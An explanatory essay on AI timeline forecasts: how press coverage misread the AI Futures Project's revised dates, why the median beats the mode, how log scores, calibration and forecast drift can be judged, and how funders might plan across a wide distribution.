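The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) sorts the mistakes into three groups. Some articles implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. Some compared the mode of the old forecast with a different statistic from the new ones. Some attributed the dates on the model's website to Kokotajlo, though by default they came from Lifland's inputs.

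The size of the "delay" depends on which figures are compared. If a bare year means the middle of that year, as the AI Futures Project assumed when it charted its old forecasts, the results for AGI are:

| Comparison | Spring 2025 | Early 2026 | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's mode with his new mode | 2027 | 2028 | 1 year |
| Kokotajlo's median with his new median | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2½ years |
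| Kokotajlo's mode with his new median | 2027 | December 2030 | About 3½ years |
| Kokotajlo's mode with Lifland's new median | 2027 | January 2035 | About 7½ years |

Kokotajlo had moved to later dates, so the newspapers were right about the direction. The first two comparisons measure that change. The other two also include the gap between a mode and a median, and the last adds a disagreement between two people. According to the AI Futures Project, the Washington Post compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new medians. The Post, the Guardian, the Independent and the Daily Mirror also compared the old mode with a date that was neither a mode nor a median.

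That date was the model's output with every input set to its median. Running the model once this way is simpler than taking the median of thousands of runs with random inputs, but it can give a noticeably different answer, for the same reason that the medians of separate stages don't add up to the median of their total. For the two stages above, median inputs would give 1.39 years, but half of the random runs would take longer than 1.68 years.

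Some inputs have no middle value. In one version of the 2025 model, AI's time horizons could grow at either a steady or an accelerating rate. With the other inputs at their medians, the accelerating version gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder and the steady one gave September 2028. The new model gave December 2031. A single run is useful for tracing why a forecast changed, and the group used it to work out how much each revision of the model had added to the date. But it doesn't show how uncertain the forecaster is, and its date isn't the one by which the forecaster gives even odds of a superhuman coder.

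The AI Futures Project accepted some of the blame. It called the comparisons with the old mode wrong but "tricky", because it hadn't reported its new mode or its old medians very prominently. It also changed the website to show Kokotajlo's inputs by default. In the comments on a forum copy of *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, one of the team said they had written to every publication's contact address. Only one replied, and it denied any error in its article.

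The forecasts soon moved earlier again. According to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, the two forecasters' medians for top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) had moved about a year and a half earlier by April, and by November the group expected AI that could replace a company's researchers to arrive in 2027.

### Is a named year heard as a deadline?

Kokotajlo's distribution for TED-AI in early 2026 shows how much a single year leaves out. The mode was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of TED-AI arriving by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord, writing for Forethought in March 2026, divided the same distribution by US presidential term:

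| Presidential term | Chance that TED-AI arrives in it |
|---|---|
| The current one | 28% |
| The next one | 35% |
| The one after that | 13% |
| Later | 24% |

The most likely single year, 2028, is in the current term, but the most likely term is the next one. The "most likely time" therefore depends on whether we divide the future into years or terms. This is another weakness of the mode, and the median doesn't have it.

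Ord thinks even the median summarizes such a distribution poorly. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance of less than one year and a 10% chance of more than 25, but if he answered "4 years", almost everyone would take him to mean between three and five. According to Ord, most people hear a named year as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining" that nothing has happened, rather than as a median, as academics may hope. He worries that when the year passes, they will write off both the people who named it and the wider community concerned about AI. He expected some of this in 2027, because so many people had heard of the scenario as a sharp prediction.

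Ord cites no survey or experiment, but press coverage is consistent with his claim. TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026) used the word "deadline" in its headline, and eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) described a leading "doomsayer" rethinking the date of humanity's end. Both appeared almost a year before 2027 began, so the complaints can start earlier than Ord suggests. Still, headline writers have their own reasons for preferring a deadline to a distribution, so their choices are weak evidence of how an ordinary listener understands "around 2030". A better test would be to ask a few hundred people what they would conclude if 2030 passed without AGI.

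Listeners who hear a deadline are sometimes right. In early 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described AI systems equivalent to a country of highly intelligent people as possible by 2026 or 2027 and "almost certainly no later than 2030". In his forecast 2030 is a deadline, while in Kokotajlo's it was the date with even odds. Someone who hears only "2030" from each can't tell the difference.

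If Ord is right, the mode is the worst year to name. On Kokotajlo's distribution, 2028 had a 73% chance of ending without TED-AI, so naming that year would probably have made him look wrong even if his probabilities were reasonable. A forecaster who names the 90% date is less likely to look wrong too early, but Kokotajlo's was after 2050, and naming it would hide a chance of more than one in four that TED-AI arrives during the current presidential term.

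The median is the best choice for general use. It doesn't depend on how we divide up time, it hardly changes when the forecaster revises their views about the next century, and it still exists if they put less than half the weight on "never". But a forecaster who names it should add that there is an even chance of a later date, because otherwise the median will look like a failed prediction half of the time.

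### Do medians exaggerate disagreement?

In the discussion under Yudkowsky's attack on Open Philanthropy's timelines, a commenter who mentioned being a friend of Cotra's argued that disagreements about AI often look more extreme when we compare people's medians than when we compare the probabilities they give for a particular date. Cotra's median in 2020 was about 2050, which sounds far from the view that AGI is close. But the commenter estimated that Cotra would have given about a 10% chance of AGI arriving between 2025 and 2036, and guessed that some people with short timelines might have said 40%.

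How much a gap between medians means depends on how broad the distributions are. Suppose one forecaster has a median of 10 years, another has a median of 20, and both have lognormal distributions with the same sigma:

| Sigma | First forecaster's chance within 10 years | Second forecaster's chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 0.03% |
| 1 | 50% | 24% |
| 2 | 50% | 36% |

If sigma is 0.2, the two forecasters contradict each other about the next decade, but if it is 2, they could plausibly have read the same evidence and weighed it slightly differently. Published AI timelines are mostly broad, which supports the commenter's point. Ord notes that the distributions Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil gave in 2023 for when remote work would be automated overlapped a great deal, despite their very different medians.

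Medians exaggerate disagreement most when the distributions have a gap in the middle. Suppose two people think that either current methods will lead to AGI by 2032, or progress will stall and AGI will arrive between 2050 and 2070. One gives the early possibility 52% and the other 48%. Their medians are about 2032 and 2051, although their probabilities differ by only four percentage points.

Ord suspects that much of the public argument has a similar cause. Some people emphasise that AI could transform the world within a few years, and others reply that 10 to 20 years is more likely. Both claims are true under Ord's distribution. He gives about a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years, which is high enough to be alarming but still leaves a later date much more likely.

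Comparing probabilities by a fixed date can also hide disagreement if the date is too near or too far away. With a sigma of 1, the forecasters with medians of 10 and 20 years give chances of 5% and 1% for the next two years, and 99% and 95% for the next hundred, but 66% and 39% for the next 15. The most useful date to ask about is the one the decision depends on. Even a modest gap can matter a great deal. Someone who would prioritize AI only if its chance of arriving by 2036 were at least 20% would act on the commenter's 40% for people with short timelines, but not on the 10% for Cotra.

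The conversation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) includes both ways of comparing forecasts. Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives 2040 as his median for full automation, while Patel's introduction says Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Those dates are 13 years apart, but they refer to different events. When Patel asked about a single event, a burst of AI progress before 2029 that produces systems more competent than any human expert, Erdil put the chance at around 20% and Kokotajlo at above 50%. They agreed that this was not a huge difference.

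Kokotajlo's own words were also more cautious than the summary. He thought full automation of AI research was slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027, but might happen in 2028 or 2029, and that progress would probably accelerate a lot afterwards.

The narrower question also showed where Kokotajlo and Erdil disagreed. Erdil traced most of the difference to whether AI systems can keep making AI research far more efficient with a fixed supply of computing power and real-world data. He thought the evidence that they can was too weak to justify a high probability. Their views were still far enough apart to come with different advice. Kokotajlo and his colleagues had called for an urgent pause or slowdown earlier that month, while Erdil thought it was too early to pause.

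## Can anyone tell whether such a forecast was good?

By 2029, we will know whether AI progress has surged in the way that Kokotajlo thought more likely than not and Erdil gave a 20% chance. Neither outcome will prove either of them wrong, because a single outcome can only disprove a forecast of 0% or 100%. To judge any other forecast, we need either many forecasts from the same person or a rule that gives partial credit for a single forecast.

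### Calibration and the logarithmic score

Forecasters are *calibrated* if events happen about as often as their probabilities imply. About 70% of the events they give a 70% chance should happen, and about half of the quantities they predict should fall in the middle half of their distributions. In one set of 16 questions about AI progress, only two answers fell in the middle half. The others fell both above and below it, which suggests that the forecasters were overconfident.

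Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. A forecaster who gives each of a hundred AI milestones a 50% chance of arriving on time is perfectly calibrated if half of them do, but can't tell anybody which ones to expect.

The *logarithmic score* also rewards forecasters for telling likely events from unlikely ones. It is the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. A probability of 100% scores 0, 50% scores −1, 25% scores −2, and 0% scores minus infinity. The unit is the bit, and a forecaster who leads a rival by one bit gave the outcome twice as much probability. The score also rewards honesty. Someone whose real credence is 40% can expect to score −0.97 by saying so, −1.09 by saying 60%, and −2.05 by saying 90%.

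The friend of Cotra's who replied to Yudkowsky's attack on Open Philanthropy used bits to estimate how badly her 2020 forecast could turn out. Cotra had given a 15% chance of AGI before 2036, and the friend guessed that some people with short timelines might have said 40%.

| | Score for 40% | Score for 15% | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI before 2036 | −1.32 | −2.74 | 1.4 bits for the first forecaster |
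| No AGI before 2036 | −0.74 | −0.23 | 0.5 bits for the second forecaster |

Suppose you trusted the two forecasters equally beforehand. If AGI arrives in time, your trust in the first should rise from 50% to 73%, and if it doesn't, your trust in the second should rise to 59%. Neither result would show that the other forecaster was foolish. If one of the two probabilities is right, the expected evidence in that forecaster's favour is only about a quarter of a bit per question. It would take 25 to 30 separate questions of this kind to reach odds of 100 to 1 in someone's favour, and the arrival of AGI is only one question.

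An exact arrival date doesn't help much more. Suppose two forecasters have lognormal distributions with a sigma of 1, one with a median of 10 years and the other with a median of 20. We can compare the probability each gave to the moment when AGI arrives:

| AGI arrives after | Lead |
|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.6 bits for the forecaster who said 10 |
| 5 years | 1.0 bit for the forecaster who said 10 |
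| 10 years | 0.3 bits for the forecaster who said 10 |
| 20 years | 0.3 bits for the forecaster who said 20 |
| 40 years | 1.0 bit for the forecaster who said 20 |

Even if AGI arrives in exactly the year one forecaster named as the median, that forecaster wins by only a third of a bit. The date also leaves most of each distribution untested. If AGI arrives in 2032, nobody will find out whether a forecaster divided the remaining probability sensibly between the 2040s and the 2090s.

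Forecasters can build a record on smaller questions, but this takes years. Open Philanthropy (2023) examined forecasts on 111 questions about AI that it had commissioned from Metaculus in 2019. By June 2023, only 69 of the questions had clear answers.

### Was Open Philanthropy's long median a harmful error?

In December 2025, Yudkowsky asked people to contradict his view of Open Philanthropy. He believed that the funder and its allies in Oxford had reached bad timelines through invalid arguments, that these beliefs had controlled its grants, and that it had promoted them at the expense of saner ones. His main example was the 30-year median in Cotra's report.

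Yudkowsky also said he would change his mind if shown that, before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, someone with shorter timelines or a higher estimate of the danger had decided where large sums went or had the funder's reputation behind them. Staff who were free to disagree in meetings would not count, and neither would a public concession that there was a 10% chance of AGI by 2036. He compared such concessions to a man in an expensive suit on a sinking ship who announces a 10% chance that it will sink as early as next week, while someone else is urging the passengers into the lifeboats.

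The replies largely confirmed his account of the funder's beliefs. A commenter with some inside knowledge agreed that, if one had to attribute beliefs to the whole organisation in 2020, they would be a median timeline of about 30 years and a 10% chance of ruin.

The claim about Oxford held up less well. Yudkowsky had presented MacAskill as a typical member of the Oxford group. MacAskill replied under the post that his own timelines had been wrong, but that he should not be treated as representative of the others. He said that Ord's median in 2017 was 15 years, and that many other people at the time, including close advisers to Open Philanthropy's staff, expected AGI in 10 to 20 years. The middle answer in Ord's exercise that year was 2034, which supports this.

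Ord and MacAskill added that these forecasts had held up well. But titotal pointed out in the same discussion that AGI had not arrived, so nobody could yet say whose timelines were bad. A forecast of 2034 can have "held up" by 2025 only by resembling what well-informed people now believe, and those people may turn out to be wrong too.

A commenter under a LessWrong copy of Yudkowsky's post tried to compare his forecast with Cotra's. The commenter took Yudkowsky's remarks to imply a median between 2028 and 2030 for AI killing everyone, and guessed that Cotra in 2020 would have said about 2056 for AI that could kill everyone and run the economy by itself. On these assumptions, Yudkowsky's forecast will look better than Cotra's if such AI arrives before 2037, and worse if it arrives later. The commenter gave a 55% chance to arrival before 2037, which put Yudkowsky very slightly ahead.

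Yudkowsky rejected the comparison. He thought it better to say "I don't know" than to say many wrong things, and he had said in his long reply to Cotra that neither of them knew. But he also told her that her timelines were too long, which is a loose forecast. The commenter objected that calling believers in 2050 fools would be very unfair if AGI arrived after 2037, so Yudkowsky seemed confident that it wouldn't. People who decline to name years, as Yudkowsky does, can't win or lose any bits.

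One related disagreement can already be scored. Yudkowsky gave a 16% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and Paul Christiano gave 8%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, so Yudkowsky's log score was one bit better than Christiano's.

Yudkowsky thinks it was plainly invalid for Cotra to derive a date from the brain's computing power. His objection doesn't depend on how accurate the date turns out to be, since an invalid argument can still produce a good date by luck. One defender called Cotra's approach the worst way of predicting timelines except for all the others, and thought its main mistake was to ignore how AI would speed up AI research. Open Philanthropy published a report on that effect two months after ChatGPT came out, and someone who had helped with it recalled a working version from December 2021.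 Kokotajlo remembered putting his own numbers into Cotra's spreadsheet and getting a median of around 2030. Yudkowsky asked why, if the method could give either 2030 or 2050, people didn't admit that their intuition came first. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuition.

The harm is the hardest part of the charge to establish. Another commenter under Yudkowsky's post argued that Open Philanthropy had aimed most of its AI safety funding at cases with timelines shorter than 30 years and risk above 10%, because staff thought they could influence those cases more. Karnofsky's 2016 statement supports this, since the reason he gave for making AI a priority was a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. A funder that assumed AI was more than 30 years away would have made very different grants.

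Yudkowsky answered that this wasn't enough. He suspected that researchers know what their funder believes and write accordingly, and that a funder who thinks AI is probably far off will end up paying for papers that do more harm than good. A former grantee remembered the opposite problem, that Open Philanthropy's staff had refused to reveal an opinion because they didn't want grantees to copy it.

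Some testimony supports the complaint about publicity. One person described a private talk in 2018 in which two people close to Open Philanthropy wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on secrecy. They feared others would conclude that AI was important but not that it was dangerous. If this was common, the public heard longer timelines than some of the funder's advisers were considering.

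Nobody in the discussion added up the grants or compared them with what a funder with a median of 15 years would have done. The replies show that a funder can have a 30-year median and still spend most of its money preparing for earlier dates. They don't settle whether the published median made other people complacent, which could have happened even if Cotra's probabilities were excellent.

### Forecasts that people can already check

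For *AI 2027*'s authors and their critics, 2025 provided a first test. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI's progress over that year. Most were early in their careers, and half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. The main results were:

| Measure | Latest figure at the end of 2024 | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
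| SWE-bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench: professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath: extremely hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The group was nearly right about two of the benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. Its revenue forecast was too low by almost half. The survey gave an outdated starting figure for revenue, but this explains only part of the error. Someone who started from the correct $6.4 billion and assumed revenue would triple would still have predicted only about $19 billion.

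Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. Together these forecasts score −3.10 bits, slightly worse than the −3 anyone would get by answering 50% each time. Compared with answering 50%, the 30% forecast lost slightly more than the other two gained, but three questions are far too few to show a lack of skill.

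Progress then outpaced the forecasts by much more. Todd joined LEAP's panel in August 2025 and predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He was more optimistic than most of the panel, but the best score was already 40% by the end of 2025, and it reached 94% in September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% a year early. Todd counts three of his formal forecasts as inside his stated ranges, and the two that missed both predicted much slower progress than occurred.

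Todd gives two explanations. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he set many of his forecasts between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. People who expect a score to gain the same number of points each year will badly underestimate how fast it rises through the middle of the range.

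The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of those problems in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given this only a 7% chance by the end of 2027, which scores −3.8 bits. He had expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas.

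A median alone isn't enough to judge how bad a forecast was, even though missing by 28 years sounds worse than giving a probability of 7%. If a researcher's forecast was lognormal with a median of 2054 and a sigma of 1, the probability it gave to a solution by September 2026 was about 0.2%. With the same median and a sigma of 2, the probability would be about 8%, slightly more than Todd's figure for a later deadline, and the forecast would lose five fewer bits.

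Earlier experts seemed to do better. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back at milestones that AI researchers had predicted in 2016 and found that all but one fell within their 90% intervals. The exception was beating people at the video game Angry Birds, which AI had not yet done. The writer would have been in awe of the researchers if a second survey hadn't cast doubt on their skill. Their forecasts also look less impressive on a stricter measure, the *Brier score*, which is the average squared gap between the probabilities and what happened, so lower is better. The 2016 forecasts scored 0.21, while saying 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The experts had little idea which milestones would come first, but they weren't systematically too early or too late, since making every predicted wait 50% longer would have worsened the score to 0.26.

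### How fast is *AI 2027* coming true?

A scenario with dated events can also be tested by comparing its schedule with what has happened so far. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) did this for their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. A pace of 100% means progress is on schedule, and 50% means everything takes twice as long. In February 2026, they put the pace of the measurable predictions at about 65% and thought most of the other predictions were on schedule. They later raised the 65% estimate to about 75%, using data up to July. Todd put the pace at 70–90% in October, which makes the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts in his comparison.

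If the pace stayed constant from April 2025, these grades would move the story's most important year as follows:

| Pace | AI takes over coding | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | January 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |

The pace may change. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected computing power and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly, which would delay the later events. The story also depends on AI speeding up AI research, which would bring those events forward.

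The grade also depends on how the graders average. Averaging by category gave 58–66% in February, but weighting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The graders preferred the lower figures, which were less flattering to them. Some measures have moved faster than the scenario predicted. In *AI 2027*, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion a year. In November, Lifland and colleagues used new METR estimates to calculate that AI was speeding up AI progress by as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later.

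Forecasters can usually find some measure that supports them, so a forecast is easier to judge if they choose the measures beforehand and say how likely they think each outcome is. In the 2023 discussion *AI Timelines*, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil described what they expected. A later comparison with 2024 found that progress had been substantially faster than in Erdil's median case and somewhat slower than Kokotajlo had described. But Kokotajlo hadn't made clear whether he was describing what he mainly expected or a fast case with perhaps a 25% chance, so readers couldn't tell how much the miss should count against him.

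### What do benchmark scores imply about arrival dates?

In the 2025 survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as well as people who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but Epoch AI found that the difference could easily be due to chance, so the results gave little reason to prefer either group's timelines. A near-term question can test a distant forecast only if people with different timelines answer it differently, and many of them disagree more about what benchmark scores mean than about what the scores will be.

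Part of the reason is that RE-Bench consists of tidy problems with quick feedback, whereas real AI research involves many simultaneous tasks and millions of lines of code. An AI can outperform experts on such problems before it can take over the research. Patel had remarked that models become more impressive at the rate people with short timelines expect, but more useful only at the slower rate people with long timelines expect. Epoch AI thought the survey largely supported this, except possibly for revenue, which had grown faster than either group predicted.

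Todd's record is similarly mixed. He badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, but he was right that most of the economy would carry on as normal and that AI would not greatly affect GDP or employment by late 2026. These results should have led someone forecasting when AI will do hard intellectual work to choose a much earlier date, but they gave someone forecasting when economic growth will reach 20% less reason to do so.

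How far a forecast should move after a new result depends on how much more likely that result was if AGI is near than if it isn't. Suppose two people each gave AGI by 2035 a 30% chance before seeing the FrontierMath score of 94%. One thinks such a score was three times as likely if AGI will arrive by 2035 as if it won't, and should move to 56%. The other thinks mathematics tests reveal almost nothing about AGI, puts the ratio at 1.2, and should move to 34%. They disagree about what the test measures, and higher scores on the same test can't settle that.

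### Ranges that can't all be right

We can sometimes detect bad calibration before any answers are known. In *AI forecasting retrospective*, the AI researcher Carlini (2025) described asking readers for 30 forecasts about AI in 2027 and 2030. For each quantity, readers gave a range they were 90% sure would contain the answer. One question was what share of human contestants the best AI system would have beaten in a major programming contest. The ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half of them could contain the true figure, whatever it turned out to be.

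If all the readers were calibrated, about 90% of their ranges should contain the answers on average. A shared surprise can make almost everyone miss on one question, but here no possible answer would have fallen within most people's ranges, so they couldn't all have been calibrated. Carlini found the same overconfidence across all the questions. Anyone unsure about the contest could easily have avoided it by answering "between 0% and 100%".

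This doesn't identify which individuals were overconfident, since a few readers with wide ranges may have been reasonable. The same reasoning applies to AI timelines. If half of a group is 90% sure that AGI will arrive between 2027 and 2035, and the other half is 90% sure it will arrive between 2045 and 2100, we already know that at least half the group will be wrong.

### Should a good forecaster keep moving in one direction?

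We can also examine how forecasters change their minds. The AI Futures Project has published the history of its two best-known forecasters' median dates for AGI:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | Unknown |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | Unknown |
| November 2020 | 2030 | Unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Mid-2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
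| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |

The first entries are rough. Kokotajlo's 2070 is a guess based on the 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040 that he had entered on Metaculus. His first figure of 2030 was for the "point of no return" rather than AGI. The drift on Metaculus was just as large. The expected wait for AGI fell from about 50 years in the early 2020s to about five by February 2025, and only about four years of that fall came from time passing.

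If your beliefs are coherent, your probability today equals the average of the probabilities you might hold later, weighted by how likely you are to hold each one. Suppose you give AGI by 2035 a 40% chance, and next year's models will either raise this to 60% or lower it to 30%. The rise must then have a one-in-three chance, because ⅓ × 60% + ⅔ × 30% = 40%. If you thought the rise and the fall equally likely, your average future probability would be 45%, and you should say 45% now. Similarly, a trader who is sure that a ticket will sell for more next month should buy it today, and keep buying until the price rises.

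The rule allows a forecast to drift in one direction for a long time, provided the forecaster couldn't be sure beforehand that it would. The invented forecaster gives a 50% chance of AGI within 10 years. If no AGI arrives and there is no other news, the chance of AGI by that same deadline falls to 47% after two years, 34% after five and 15% after eight. The forecaster's credence falls every year in half of the possible futures, and in the other half it jumps to 100% when AGI arrives.

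The rule applies to probabilities and to the mean date, but not to the median. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance that AGI will arrive in 2030 and a 40% chance that it will arrive in 2060, and will find out next year which it is. Their median today is 2030. Next year it will be either 2030 or 2060, so it can only stay the same or move later. A coherent forecaster can therefore know in advance which way their median might move.

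It is therefore better to measure drift by the probability of arrival by a fixed date. A coherent forecaster who gives an event a 5% chance has at most a 10% chance of ever raising that to 50%. The event should happen in half of the cases where the forecaster reaches 50%, so if the chance of reaching 50% were above 10%, the event would have been more than 5% likely from the start.

If the Metaculus forecast had the same shape as the invented forecaster's when its median was 50 years away, it gave AGI only about a 5% chance by 2030. By 2025, it gave close to 50%. A single coherent forecaster would have had no more than about a one-in-ten chance of changing that much. Kokotajlo's change sounds larger but was less surprising, because in 2018 he already gave a 30% chance by 2040. A coherent forecaster would have up to a three-in-eight chance of raising that to, say, 80%.

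A commenter compared Cotra's 2020 model with her later views. In the model, transformative AI had about a 5% chance of arriving by 2028 and about a 10% chance by 2032. Her later forecasts were roughly 25% and 50%, but they were for a less demanding milestone, so her views changed less than these figures suggest. Even if the figures were directly comparable, up to one in five coherent forecasters could change their estimates that much.

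A large drift is therefore some evidence that the earlier forecasts were overconfident or that people reacted too slowly to news. The evidence is weaker than the number of people who drifted may suggest, because they were all reacting to the same few AI systems. The people forecasting on Metaculus also changed over the years, which may explain some of the movement in its forecasts.

Slow reactions are easier to recognise if the news was already public. In November 2026, many people shortened their timelines after METR reported on how fast Anthropic was progressing. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz thought many of them were updating late, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing their internal pace. Anyone who had expected METR to confirm those accounts should have shortened their timelines months earlier.

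Forecasters sometimes revise their timelines for reasons other than news about AI. Lifland moved his median from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024 at least partly because he was spending time with people who had shorter timelines. In July 2025 he added two years to his median, partly because of corrections to his group's model. Earlier, he had deliberately leaned towards later dates because he thought people interested in AI safety were a self-selected group with short timelines.

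None of this shows which way the next revision will go. Kokotajlo's median moved 43 years earlier in the roughly four years to late 2022. Someone who expected the trend to continue would have predicted an even earlier date. Instead, the median stayed at 2027 for two years and then moved later by more than three years, partly because he found Lifland's arguments convincing. In April 2026 it moved earlier again, and the group noted in the subtitle of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that it had said it would update in both directions.

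## How should the answer be stated and used?

People have to act on AI timelines long before anyone can tell which forecasts were good. In a March 2026 essay for Forethought, Ord argued that people should stop trying to settle whether timelines are short or long. Because informed people continue to disagree, Ord thinks the forecast should be a wide distribution and plans should allow for the whole range. Ord's own 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years.

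Ord doesn't think this much uncertainty entitles an official to pick whichever date is convenient because experts can't rule it out. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Waiting for the uncertainty to clear is no better, because it probably won't clear until AI is already changing the world, when only hasty responses will be possible. In a later interview, Ord added that the town needs an evacuation plan in case the volcano erupts within a year, but should also start on earthworks to divert the lava, which take longer to build.

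### Does disagreement justify a wide distribution?

Ord gives two reasons for thinking so. First, the people who disagree are intelligent and well informed, and they come from different fields, so no individual can judge all of their evidence. Someone with a narrow distribution has to assume that hardly any of these people see things more clearly than they do, although when equals disagree, the other person is right about half the time. Second, many experts are themselves very unsure. Ord cites a set of leading estimates from 2023, each with an 80% interval at least 50 years wide.

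New evidence hasn't ended the disagreement. On 5 November 2026, METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI was helping. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, and that OpenAI then published richer data showing only a small speed-up on a similar measure. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks AI can manage in real work are much shorter than influential forecasts imply. Lifland and colleagues read METR's report and concluded that an AI able to replace a company's researchers would probably arrive in 2027. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz put the chance of that somewhat below 50%.

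One objection is that some forecasters know more than others. Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. Someone who assumed that the leaders' six-month predictions would take 6 to 18 months to come true would have done pretty well.

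If some people know more, their forecasts should count for more. But this narrows the combined distribution less than one might expect. Suppose one forecaster has a median of 4 years and another has a median of 20, and both have lognormal distributions with a sigma of 1. Averaging their probabilities with different weights gives:

| Weight on the first forecaster | 10% chance within | 50% chance within | 90% chance within |
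|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.1 years | 4 years | 14 years |
| 80% | 1.3 years | 5.2 years | 27 years |
| 50% | 1.7 years | 8.9 years | 48 years |

Someone who trusts the first forecaster four times as much as the second still gets a 90% date almost twice as far away as the first forecaster's. To dismiss the late dates, they would have to be nearly certain that the second forecaster is wrong, and 18 months of results can't justify that much confidence about the 2040s.

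But disagreement is a reason for a wider distribution only if people are forecasting the same event, and often they aren't. It also doesn't determine how wide the distribution should be. Someone could accept everything Ord says about disagreement and still put the upper end of their 80% interval at 40 years instead of 100.

### Planning for the likeliest term

Ord divided Kokotajlo's early-2026 distribution for top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) into three US presidential terms and everything later. The next term was the most likely, at 35%, so a funder who prepared only for that term would have a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong period.

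Suppose the funder can prepare separately for each of the four periods. The best projects get money first, so a quarter of the budget produces half the benefit of the whole budget. If the funder spends everything on the next term, there is a 35% chance of getting the full benefit and a 65% chance of getting nothing, so the expected benefit is 35% of the maximum. If the funder divides the money equally among the periods, it is certain to get 50% of the maximum.

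This result depends on each extra dollar doing less good than the last. That is realistic for a large funder, but one person's work is too small a part of the total to use up the best opportunities. That person can expect 35% of the maximum by specialising in the next term, compared with 25% from dividing their time equally. Ord accepts this, and wants the community as a whole to cover the range without every individual having to hedge.

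Ord thinks governments, academics and civil society do too little to prepare for early arrival. People who already work on AI risk may have the opposite problem, since many of them seem to be betting on early dates, though Ord admits it is hard to know everything they are working on. One reader disagreed, arguing that research on problems other than alignment hardly ever considers how to solve them if AI comes soon.

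Probabilities also go out of date. By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65% if nobody deliberately slowed development much. The current presidential term lasts a year longer than that, so it may now be the term in which TED-AI is most likely to arrive. A funder who in March had committed everything to the next term might already regret it.

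### A quick project or a large one?

Suppose someone can choose between a project that yields 1 unit of value after two years and one that yields 3 units after eight. Either yields nothing if AI arrives first. The invented forecaster, with a median of 10 years and a sigma of 1, gives a 95% chance that AI takes more than two years and a 59% chance that it takes more than eight. The expected value is 0.95 for the two-year project and about 1.8 for the eight-year project, so the eight-year project is better.

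The ranking flips when the larger project's advantage in value is smaller than the quick project's advantage in its chance of finishing. With the same sigma and different medians, the results are:

| Median | Chance AI takes over 2 years | Chance AI takes over 8 years | The larger project is better if it is worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 66% | 16% | 4.0 times as much |
| 5 years | 82% | 32% | 2.6 times as much |
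| 10 years | 95% | 59% | 1.6 times as much |
| 20 years | 99% | 82% | 1.2 times as much |

A project worth three times as much remains the better choice until the median falls to just over four years.

The width of the distribution can matter more than the median. If the median is 5 years but sigma is only 0.2, the chance that AI takes more than eight years is below 1%, and the larger project would have to be worth over 100 times as much. Someone who treats "five years" as nearly certain will therefore reject projects that make sense under a broad distribution with the same median.

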